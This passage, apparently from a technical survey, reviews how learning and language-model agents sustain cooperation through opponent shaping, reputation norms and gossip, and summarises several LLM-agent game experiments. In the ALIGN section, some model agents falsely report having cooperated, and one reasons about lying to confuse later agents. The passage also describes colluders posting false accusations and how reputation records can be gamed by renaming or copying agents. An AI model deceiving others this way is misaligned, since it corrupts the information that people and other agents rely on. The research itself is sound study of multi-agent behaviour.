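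*A*₁(*t*) + *βγ* · *S*(*t*) · *A*₂(*t*), where *S*(*t*) = Σ *γ*^(*t*−*k*) *A*₁(*k*), summed over all earlier rounds *k*.

As in ordinary training, the advantage *A*₁(*t*) is how much better things went for agent 1 than expected, and *A*₂(*t*) is the same for the co-player. *S*(*t*) adds up agent 1's past advantages, so it measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. The discount factor *γ*, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight. *β* sets the strength of the whole added term, and at *β* = 0 the agent is a naive learner.

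The sign of the product *S*(*t*) · *A*₂(*t*) determines whether the added term makes a move more or less likely:

| Agent 1's past dealings | Move that helps the co-player | Move that hurts the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Went well | More likely | Less likely |
| Went badly | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose *βγ* = 0.5 and agent 1 makes a move that loses it 1 point and loses the co-player 2 points, relative to what each expected. If *S*(*t*) is −4, the new advantage is −1 + 0.5 × (−4) × (−2) = 3, so training makes this retaliation more likely. If *S*(*t*) is +4, the new advantage is −5, so training makes the move less likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

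Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's extra term, like their own, is built from products of the two players' advantages, and that their own term is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so their method does not help a pair that has already settled there to leave it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to more than two players by summing the products for all the other players.

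### Language models that reciprocate

Piche and colleagues, who found that naive training made language models greedy, also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, sometimes pairing it with earlier versions of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperated, but against a program that always defected they lost only the first round. The table gives average points per round in the two bargaining games, over eight training runs.

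| Pairing | *Split No-Comm* | *Trust-and-Split* |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent against a cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against a greedy agent | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents earned about 86% of the highest possible total when playing each other in *Split No-Comm*. Against greedy agents, they scored only slightly less than they would have by being greedy themselves. In the same game, a cooperator that never retaliated got only 68.3 points against a greedy agent's 141.7. The trained agents also exploited such cooperators to some extent, so they had learned self-interested reciprocity rather than general concern for the other side.

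The added term was necessary because training against earlier versions of the agent had not been enough to prevent greedy play. Without these earlier versions as opponents, Advantage Alignment still produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and *Trust-and-Split*, but its score in *Split No-Comm* fell to 82.7, about what greedy agents score. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate was simpler and worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games.

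Advantage Alignment uses the co-player's advantage, *A*₂(*t*), so training requires the co-player's rewards as well as the agent's own. The trained model doesn't need them. A developer can supply both sets of rewards when it trains copies of one model in games it designed, but usually can't when it trains on real negotiations with another company's agent, because that agent's goals are private.

Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings for Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model from another family, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model began to produce malformed text. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so tuning might fix the failure, but so far the method has worked only on Qwen models.

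### Stronger opponents and unfamiliar games

Mutual pressure leads to fair terms when both sides can apply it about equally well. Otherwise, the better shaper usually takes more, as LOLA did from naive learners and M-FOS did from LOLA. To test whether LOLA could be exploited this way, Foerster and colleagues built a second-order LOLA agent, which anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one. It scored −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent's −1.14. This suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit, but resisting one kind of attacker is weak evidence that an agent is safe from others. Foerster and colleagues cautioned that other search methods might succeed, and the genetic algorithm later did.

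The same caution applies to the Advantage Alignment agents. A selfish learner ended up cooperating with frozen copies of them. It was a much harder test than a fixed greedy program, but it was still a naive learner. A shaper that planned across many games might find a weakness in the agents, especially if they kept learning.

The danger is more direct for the agents that Weis and colleagues trained, because their cooperation depends on being open to influence. The frozen agent in the second stage shows what can happen when only one side has learned to exploit that openness. Agents from the full mixed training may resist better, since they have faced extortion themselves. Freezing one of them and training a new shaper against it would test this.

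*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about equally often with both kinds of program, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up with more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

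Changing the game can do as much damage as introducing a stronger opponent. The learning rule that produced tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma produced head-on collisions in Chicken, where an agent does best to give in to a threat but both agents lose heavily if both threaten. Training that leads an agent to cooperate in one game may therefore fail in another.

Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning with varied co-players could be enough to make language models cooperate, since these models already learn in context and train on a great variety of material. The models that Piche and colleagues trained naively could also learn in context, yet they became greedy, even when they also played against their own earlier versions. Those earlier versions were probably much less varied than random strategies, though. The two results are compatible if cooperation depends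 on the variety of co-players during reinforcement learning, rather than on what a model learned before it. One way to test this would be to train a language model against a wide range of fixed strategies in half its games. A second test would be to remove the varied co-players once the model cooperates and continue training. A deployed agent might face similar conditions if it learns mostly from interacting with agents like itself.

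## How reputation can support cooperation among strangers

The strategies in the previous sections work by rewarding or punishing a co-player that the agent will meet again, so they don't help an agent that meets a different stranger every time. Cooperating can still benefit that agent if later partners know how it treated earlier ones. This is called indirect reciprocity, in which agents help or refuse a partner because of how that partner treated others.

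### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose agents play the donation game, in which helping costs *c* points and gives the other player *b*. Each agent meets a new partner in every round, and both decide at the same time whether to help. Every agent has a public label, good or bad, and agents help good partners and refuse bad ones. An agent that refuses a good partner saves *c* points but becomes bad. If another round follows, which has probability δ, its next partner refuses and the agent loses *b* points. By helping in that round, the agent can become good again. A refusal therefore brings no net gain if

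δ*b* ≥ *c*, or δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.2. At δ = 0.9, an agent that refuses saves 1 point but loses 4.5 on average. At δ = 0.1 it loses only 0.5 on average, so a selfish agent refuses. Grim trigger has the same threshold in this game, because the agent loses *b* whether the victim or a stranger punishes it.

Strangers can punish defection only if they know about it. If a partner knows the agent's label with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good, the expected loss falls to δ*qb*, and cooperation requires δ*q* ≥ *c*/*b*. At δ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 0.22. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) found a similar condition for evolving populations, in which the probability of knowing the recipient's image must exceed *c*/*b*.

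### Image scoring and its repair

Nowak and Sigmund studied a rule called image scoring, under which an agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, whoever the recipient is. Refusing to help a defector saves an agent 1 point but lowers its own score, which loses it 4.5 points at δ = 0.9. A selfish agent therefore helps defectors too, and once everyone does so, a bad score no longer reduces an agent's payoff. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the rule's "Achilles heel".

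In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that image scoring was stable among learning agents when δ*q* > *c*/*b*, where δ is the weight an agent gives its next reward. But their agents always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones, which removed the temptation to help defectors.

The solution is to also consider the recipient's reputation when judging an act. A rule for assigning reputations is called a social norm. A first-order norm such as image scoring uses only the act, a second-order norm also uses the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the agent's own reputation. The table shows the label an agent receives under four norms. The last column is the agent's gain from helping a bad partner instead of refusing, with *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9.

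| Norm | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Gain from helping bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | +3.5 |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | −1 |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | −5.5 |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | −1 |

Shunning also makes it worthwhile to refuse defectors, but anyone who meets a defector becomes bad whatever they do, so bad labels spread.

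Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that keep cooperation stable despite occasional errors, and in 2004 and 2006 described a group now called the leading eight. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) list them side by side in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Under all eight, helping a good partner makes an agent good, refusing one makes it bad, and a good agent that refuses a bad partner stays good. The norms differ on whether a good agent that helps a bad partner stays good (two options) and on which labels a bad agent gets for helping and for refusing another bad agent (four options), which gives eight combinations. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the acting agent's own reputation.

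These norms can remain stable despite many errors, as long as everyone sees the same labels. If each new label is wrong with probability μ, Glynatsi and colleagues' condition for helping a good partner becomes (1 − 2μ)*b* > *c* for second-order norms in an endless game. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, stern judging is stable at error rates below 40%. But stability doesn't guarantee much cooperation. At an error rate of 30%, nearly a third of agents are labeled bad at any time, even though everyone follows the norm.

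Punishment is less precise in groups, because holding back from a common pool to punish one player also hurts the others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed games in which three players contribute to such a pool. Under the 128 norms that did best, players with a good reputation contribute if both co-players also have one, and hold back if exactly one co-player has a bad reputation. For 12 of these norms, the population had a tipping point at which too few agents had a good reputation. Past that point, agents with a bad reputation could hardly regain a good one, and the population slid into general defection.

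### When judges disagree

The leading eight norms assume that everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose agent A mistakenly believes that B is bad and refuses to help. C, who thinks B is good, considers the refusal unjustified and now thinks A is bad. D, who also thinks B is bad, still thinks A is good. The disagreement about B has led to another about A, and each later meeting can add more. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how disagreements multiply like this when agents judge privately.

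The damage varies between norms. In *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025), judging, the strictest of the leading eight norms, splits a fully connected society into many hostile groups and produces the least cooperation of the eight. According to *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), earlier simulations showed that the leading eight fail when judgements are private and can be mistaken, and agents that always help or always refuse can enter the population.

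A public register of ratings would restore agreement among AI agents. It would also spread each mistaken rating to everyone, but under the leading eight norms an agent can recover from a mistaken rating by helping one good partner. This doesn't work for private disagreement, because the same act can improve an agent's standing with one observer and damage it with another.

### Reputation as a belief about type

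Economists often use "reputation" in a different sense, to mean a belief about a player's hidden type, such as whether the player is selfish or committed to reciprocity. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson used such beliefs to explain cooperation in games with a known last round, where backward induction predicts none. They assumed a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat, although the arithmetic is easier if that player is committed to grim trigger instead.

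Take a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Both players are selfish, but player 2 sees a 10% chance that player 1 is committed to grim trigger. Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the current one. If player 2 defects now, it gets at most 5 points in this round and 1 in each later round, or *n* + 4 in total. A grim-trigger player would never forgive the defection, and a selfish one would have no reason left to cooperate. If player 2 instead cooperates until player 1 defects, it earns 3*n* points against the committed type and at least *n* − 1 against a selfish one. Cooperating is better if

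0.1 × 3*n* + 0.9 × (*n* − 1) > *n* + 4,

which is true when at least 25 rounds are left.

Player 1 now has a reason to hide its selfishness. With 26 or more rounds left, it earns 2 more points by cooperating once and then defecting than by defecting immediately. Both players therefore cooperate for at least the first 75 rounds. In a 1,000-round game, they would cooperate for at least the first 975, because the length of the uncertain final phase depends on the 10%, not on the length of the game.

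During those 75 rounds, a selfish player 1 makes the same moves as a committed one, so an observer cannot tell from its clean record which type it is. A good label under the leading eight, by contrast, gives agents a reason to cooperate even if everyone knows that all of them are selfish. An agent can also regain a good label after a defection, whereas a single unprovoked defection ends the belief that someone is a committed reciprocator.

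### Whether learning agents find these norms

Refusing everyone remains an equilibrium even under an ideal norm, because an agent gains nothing from a good label if nobody acts on it. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether learners could avoid this outcome. Ten Q-learning agents played a prisoner's dilemma with random partners, and a central judge labelled them using the stern judging norm. When *b* was five times *c*, the agents cooperated barely more than under a norm that labelled everyone bad. Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict at least 70% cooperation in the same conditions. Even when *b* was ten times *c*, the learners reached only about 40% cooperation.

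The researchers then replaced some learners with fixed agents that helped only good partners. When these fixed agents made up 20% of the population, the rest reliably learned to cooperate. The learners adopted the fixed agents' rule instead of helping everyone, because stern judging labels anyone who helps a bad partner as bad. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) found a similar pattern in a model of mixed populations. Artificial agents that helped only good partners supported cooperation among people, while those that always helped gave people a reason to defect.

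Anastassacos and colleagues also tried introspective self-play, in which each agent imagines meeting itself. Its reward becomes

α*U* + (1 − α)*S*,

where *U* is the payoff from the real encounter and *S* the payoff from the imagined one. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, partly because some agents learned to help those with the label "good" and others those with the label "bad". Adding just 5% seeded agents settled what the labels meant and brought cooperation to at least 90%. But introspection also changes the game. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and α = 0.6, a policy of helping partners like oneself earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points from the imagined meeting, more than the 0.6 it pays for helping in the real one. Selfish agents would not have that incentive.

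In the hardest version, the agents also had to learn how to assign labels, with no reward for judging well. Without help, defection became widespread. Seeding half the population produced only 30% cooperation among the learners, but adding introspection raised this to 80%. In three-quarters of cases, the agents then settled on image scoring, despite its theoretical flaw.

Learning to help is difficult partly because the reward comes later and from someone else. In the earlier donation game with a reciprocating co-player, the gradient for helping was *br* − *c*, where *r* measured how strongly the co-player returned help. With reputation, *r* is the product of how much helping improves the agent's reputation and how much a better reputation increases later partners' help. If judges ignore the act or partners ignore the reputation, *r* is zero and the agent learns to refuse.

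*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) gave a learner a way to calculate this chain of effects. The learner uses others' public behaviour to model how they act and judge, then follows the gradient through those models. Against a fixed population that used the simple standing or stern judging norm, it earned 99% as much as under full cooperation. Standard methods ended up treating every partner the same. The result shows that an agent can learn to fit into a society with a working norm, but not that a society of learners would create one.

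Simpler learners can also succeed if the link between an action and its reward is clear enough. In Smit and Santos (2024), *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, each agent counted any help it received as a reward for its own last decision as a donor. When *b* was ten times *c*, 50 Q-learners under stern judging came close to the level of cooperation that theory predicts, though several other norms that are stable in theory failed. At lower ratios, success depended on how many agents started out cooperative. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners could see their own reputation as well as their partner's, and simulated populations in which every agent began by refusing to help reached each of the leading eight strategies. Anastassacos and colleagues describe their learners as responding to the partner's reputation. If those agents could not see their own, they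 had no direct way to learn that a good reputation was worth more than a bad one, which might explain part of the difference in results.

In all these successes, someone other than the agents supplied the norm. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to having agents discover one unaided. Its ten agents learned both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, which they shared with their neighbours. They came to cooperate, while agents trained with PPO alone came to defect. The norms the ten agents learned did not resemble the leading eight. In fully connected networks, agents tended to refuse partners they had just cooperated with and help those they had just refused.

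Even these agents had help, because the training penalised them for departing from their neighbours' average ratings. The agents also based ratings on their last two meetings with the same partner, so direct reciprocity may account for some of the cooperation. Other recent successes changed the reward itself. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made reputation part of what its agents maximise, and *Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made agents in reputable neighbourhoods value their neighbours' payoffs.

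### Copying, updating and renaming

All these models assume that a reputation label stays with one agent, but the operator of a software agent can rename it, run many copies of it or replace its weights.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed what happens when people can change their names, with online traders in mind. If strangers treat every new name as good, an agent can refuse to help, take a new name and start again. Some classic models allow this, such as Robert Sugden's version of standing, described in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, in which everybody begins in good standing. Friedman and Resnick concluded that newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have earned trust.

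In the example with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, treating newcomers as bad for one round is enough, because taking a new name is then no better than keeping a bad label. But honest newcomers also go without help for that round. If a new agent replaces each one that leaves, a share 1 − δ of the population is new at any time, so a tenth of all help is lost at δ = 0.9 and half at δ = 0.5. An AI agent that exists for a single task would always be a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's alternatives were to charge for new names or to give each person one anonymous identifier that they cannot replace.

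Copying weakens dues as a deterrent. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies under one good name and keeps a second good name in reserve. Establishing the second name meant losing 5 points of help. If all the copies refuse to help in the same round, they save 1,000 points, and the operator can then move them to the second name. Dues would have to grow with the number of copies to prevent this.

After an agent is updated, its record may no longer describe it. Changing the weights can change the agent's disposition, and Pal and colleagues found that even adding a sentence to the prompt can replace one strategy with another. Who the record should be attached to therefore depends on what others use it for.

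| Record follows | What it helps to predict | Who has a reason to protect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Conduct later in the same task | Nobody, once the task ends | The next instance starts clean |
| Model version, with its prompt and tools | Conduct of copies with the same setup | Developer and operator, while they use that version | An update makes it out of date |
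| Operator | How carefully the operator chooses and supervises agents | Operator | It mixes the conduct of different agents |

When reputation is a belief about an agent's type, it is natural to attach it to the model version with its prompt and tools, since these produce the behaviour. A reputation meant to work as an incentive has to attach to someone who can change the behaviour and will still be there to bear the consequences, usually the operator. A record of each instance is still useful for tracing who did what.

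Proposals for agent identity connect these levels in different ways. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would give each instance an identifier that others could use to look up information about the system behind it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) would have agents carry credentials that link them to the person who authorised them and state what they may do. *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, represents each agent's identity as a token and provides a public register for feedback. The owner can transfer this token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's name and good record, then run a different model under that name.

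A marketplace could guard against this by keeping separate records for the operator and each version. After an update or a sale, the new version would start with small transactions, and any harm it did would count against the operator's whole fleet. This would limit what an exploiter could gain from a reputation it hadn't earned, but honest operators would also have to start small again after every update.

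## Reputation experiments with language-model agents

The learning agents in the previous section had to discover how to use a label such as "good". Language models have already been trained on human writing about reputation, so they might help strangers with a good record without further training. Experiments since late 2024 have found levels of cooperation ranging from very little to complete. The experiments differ in what the agents could see, what goal the prompt gave them and whether cooperating could benefit them at all.

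### Ten generations of written advice

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (December 2024), Vallinder and Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a version of the donation game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each started with 10 units and alternated between giving and receiving. A donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could never repay its donor.

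Before the first round, every agent wrote its own strategy. For each donation decision, the agent's prompt contained this strategy, both players' resources and information about the recipient's past conduct. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each group went through ten generations. The models' weights never changed, so whatever a group learned passed from one generation to the next as text.

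Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups came to cooperate and had the highest average scores. Over the generations, their strategies developed more elaborate ways to punish free riders, and some took into account how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. GPT-4o groups became more distrustful and cautious, and scored lowest. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups scored in between, and their strategies hardly developed. When agents could also pay to punish others, Claude groups scored even higher, while the other two models did not benefit. Results also varied between runs of the same model, apparently because the first generation happened to write different strategies in each run.

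The survival rule worked against cooperation. An agent survived by finishing in the richer half of its own group, and every gift gave a rival twice what the donor gave up. Unless others refuse to help stingy agents, the stingiest finish richest and pass on their advice. Generous groups therefore needed some form of punishment to stay generous, and only Claude's groups developed it. The ranking of the three models is now mainly of historical interest, since all of them are several generations old.

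### Leaving a bad partner

Vallinder and Hughes assigned partners at random. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Ren, Fu and colleagues let agents choose whom to keep dealing with. (MASs are multi-agent systems.) Their system, RepuNet, takes each agent through three steps after an encounter:

1. The agent writes or revises a short description of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It does the same for itself, based on how it thinks others see it. Ren and colleagues call these peer-reputation and self-reputation.
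2. If the encounter left it satisfied or dissatisfied, it can gossip about the partner. Listeners then revise their own opinion of that partner.
3. It decides whether it is willing to meet the partner again. A listener can also cut ties with a former partner because of gossip, but it cannot form a tie with someone it has never met.

The language model makes all these judgements itself, without a formula for updating the scores. Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary resource-sharing task and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed in all three without RepuNet. With it, agents with good reputations formed lasting clusters and shut out those who exploited others. The agents preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas people tend to prefer bad news.

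In the ablations, removing any single component lowered cooperation, and sometimes cooperation collapsed completely. This shows that the components depend on one another, but not how much cooperation reputation could support alone. Cutting ties is a strong punishment that does little harm to the punisher. Agents that keep the same partners can also reward and punish each other directly, so some of the cooperation may be direct reciprocity.

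### Public messages in five tones

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled out both alternatives in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In their framework, ALIGN, agents could neither choose their partners nor meet the same one twice. The researchers also criticise RepuNet for including altruistic agents from the start.

The main test was a donation game in which the donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. Nine copies of a model each met the other eight once, four times as donor and four times as recipient. Only the two agents in a meeting saw what the donor did. The recipient then posted a message about it to a public log, choosing one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Donors could see the whole log and their own past experience before deciding whether to help. The prompt described every agent as self-interested,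 far-sighted and rational.

Without messages, later partners cannot know what a donor did, so a donor who helps loses a point and gains nothing. If agents know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation even with messages. With messages and no known end, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/5, the same threshold as for public labels. (Zhu and colleagues use a discount factor, which plays the same role as δ.) In that equilibrium, recipients report truthfully, but only because their payoff does not depend on what they write.

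The table shows how often donors helped, as a percentage averaged over five runs. Cooperation is an equilibrium only in the second column of figures.

| Model | No messages, no known end | Messages, no known end | Messages, known last round | Messages, no known end, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
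| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |

Messages raised cooperation in all eight models. DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini also stopped cooperating almost entirely when cooperating could not benefit them. GPT-4o mini helped nearly every time with messages, even at δ = 0.1, where the prospect of future help is worth only half a point.

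Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate when it doesn't benefit them. The table shows a less clear division between the two groups. DeepSeek without thinking also defected when there were no messages or when the last round was known. Zhu and colleagues count Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, although both are instruction-tuned versions. The evidence for strategic cooperation is much stronger for the other two models in that group.

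Turning on messages also added a notice to the prompt that the recipient would publish a permanent report and that future agents might act on it. This complicates the comparison between the first two columns, because the prompt drew attention to the incentive as well as creating it.

### Are words better than a simple mark?

The models usually praised donors who helped. When a donor refused, models in the reasoning group mostly criticised the donor, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. To test whether this language mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or a 1. One version of the prompt explained that 1 was a positive signal and 0 a warning, while the other didn't explain what the numbers meant.

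The cooperation rate for o4-mini was 99% when the marks were explained and 20% when they were not. For DeepSeek in thinking mode, the rates were 100% and 82%. A mark with an agreed meaning therefore worked as well as a written message for these two models. Several weaker models cooperated less with explained marks than with messages. Qwen's rate, for example, fell from 69% to 36%. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that language adds something a mark cannot replace. But Qwen's results varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 24 and 14 percentage points, and the other declines were also small compared with the variation.

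### False reports and hostile entrants

Messages could be false without any planned deception. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused, and Qwen condemned a donor who had helped. These errors occurred in the main experiment, so the cooperation rates above already reflect them.

In a further experiment, donors could also post their own account. DeepSeek in thinking mode still helped every time and always reported truthfully, and o4-mini helped 94% of the time and was truthful in 97% of its reports. Three other models cooperated much less than in the main experiment, with Llama falling from 94% to 15%, Kimi from 73% to 22% and Qwen from 69% to zero. Llama's reports were truthful 15% of the time, the same as its cooperation rate, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped.

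In the first round, one Qwen agent decided to refuse and claim that it had cooperated. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but reasoned that later agents would be unsure whom to believe. Lying did not benefit the Qwen agents, because everyone refused and they earned nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to dishonest self-reports. This was true for the strongest models, but for the other three, letting donors report on their own actions removed most of the benefit of gossip.

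Zhu and colleagues also added agents designed to exploit the group. One always refused to help and never posted messages, and the others gradually stopped helping it as bad reports accumulated. In another test, two colluders always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders, partly because they could compare the accusations with their own experience. This was a mild test, though, because most messages still came from regular agents, and an operator who ran many accounts could fill the log with false reports.

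Gossip, in the form of public reviews, also helped in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. High-quality products cost sellers more to make, and buyers had to decide whether to trust sellers with an expensive custom order. With DeepSeek in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% and the share of custom purchases from 8% to 95%. Reviews hardly changed GPT-4o mini's total earnings.

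### Four kinds of mechanism in four dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also presented at ICML, tested whether reputation works better than other ways of supporting cooperation, which ALIGN does not show. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both with low reasoning effort), Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The models played the same four types of game as in *The Memory Curse*, with instructions to maximise their own total points.

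In the repeated game (δ = 0.8), agents met the same co-players and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, their co-players changed at random every round. In one version, agents saw what their current co-player had done in its last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw what that co-player's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and so on for those partners' own earlier partners.

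The other two mechanisms, mediation and contracts, changed what agents could commit to. In mediation, each agent could let a mediator choose its move. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. In this study's prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player whose co-player delegates gets 2 points by also delegating and at most 1 by acting alone. Contracts attached payments to moves. If each player must pay 2 points to a co-player who cooperates, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the co-player does, and defecting earns only 1. Agents proposed the mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

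Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of these mechanisms can make full cooperation an equilibrium if future rounds are likely enough and any limited record is long enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all of them. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are rescaled from the average payoffs in each game.

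| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, co-player's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
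| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time outside the public goods game. The newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning.

The trust game makes reputation look more effective than it was. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, they get 0 and 20 points, which average to 10, the same as if both had cooperated. The score for this game therefore depends only on how often the first player invests. In the other three games, the two reputation systems averaged 0.21 and 0.16, compared with 0.49 for repetition.

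Contracts did best on average, partly because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Contracts also moved points between models. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have benefited them, which lowered the results for mediation.

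The averages in the table give each model an equal share of the population. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned more. Without a mechanism, the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99, because models that cooperated reliably with each other replaced the rest. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because agents in those games had no fixed co-players whose results could be compared.

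### A clean last move did not earn trust

In the reputation games, models cooperated less with a co-player who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. When the co-player had just defected, the models defected in return 80–100% of the time. Uncertainty about the other players came up in the models' written reasoning for 58% of decisions, but the idea of returning good treatment almost never did.

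But co-players lack a record only in the first round, so this also compares the first round with later ones. By the later rounds, an agent may have met several defectors itself. A co-player who cooperated last time may also have defected in the two rounds before that. To find out whether a good record itself lowers cooperation, researchers would have to hold the round and the agent's own experience fixed and change only the co-player's record.

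The early rounds may also explain why, in the prisoner's dilemma, the score with the simpler reputation system fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.32 at δ = 0.9, even though a higher δ gives selfish agents more reason to cooperate. Every game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and later rounds were then given less weight according to δ. The first round counts for about 30% of the score at δ = 0.7 but only about 10% at δ = 0.9. If cooperation declines during a game, this weighting makes the score fall as δ rises, even if agents behave the same way at both values of δ.

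Showing the models two past rounds instead of three also raised the scores of both reputation systems, to 0.49 and 0.54. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long records badly, as in the memory curse. But four rounds did no worse than three, so the evidence that scores fall steadily as records get longer is weak.

### Why ALIGN and CoopEval differ

In ALIGN, gossip raised cooperation above 90% for five of the eight models, while the reputation systems in CoopEval led to far less cooperation. The table compares the set-ups of all four studies.

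| Study | What agents saw | Goal or instructions | Could cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Recipient's past conduct, both players' resources, own written strategy | Finish with as many units as possible; the richer half survive | Not with a known last round, but agents did not know the length |
| Ren and colleagues | Written reputations, scores and gossip | Decide in line with a personal description | Possibly, if losing partners costs more than defecting gains |
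| Zhu and colleagues | Public messages and own experience | Maximise own long-run reward | Yes, with messages, no known end and δ of at least 0.2 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Moves and points from the last three rounds | Maximise own total points | Yes, at δ = 0.8 |

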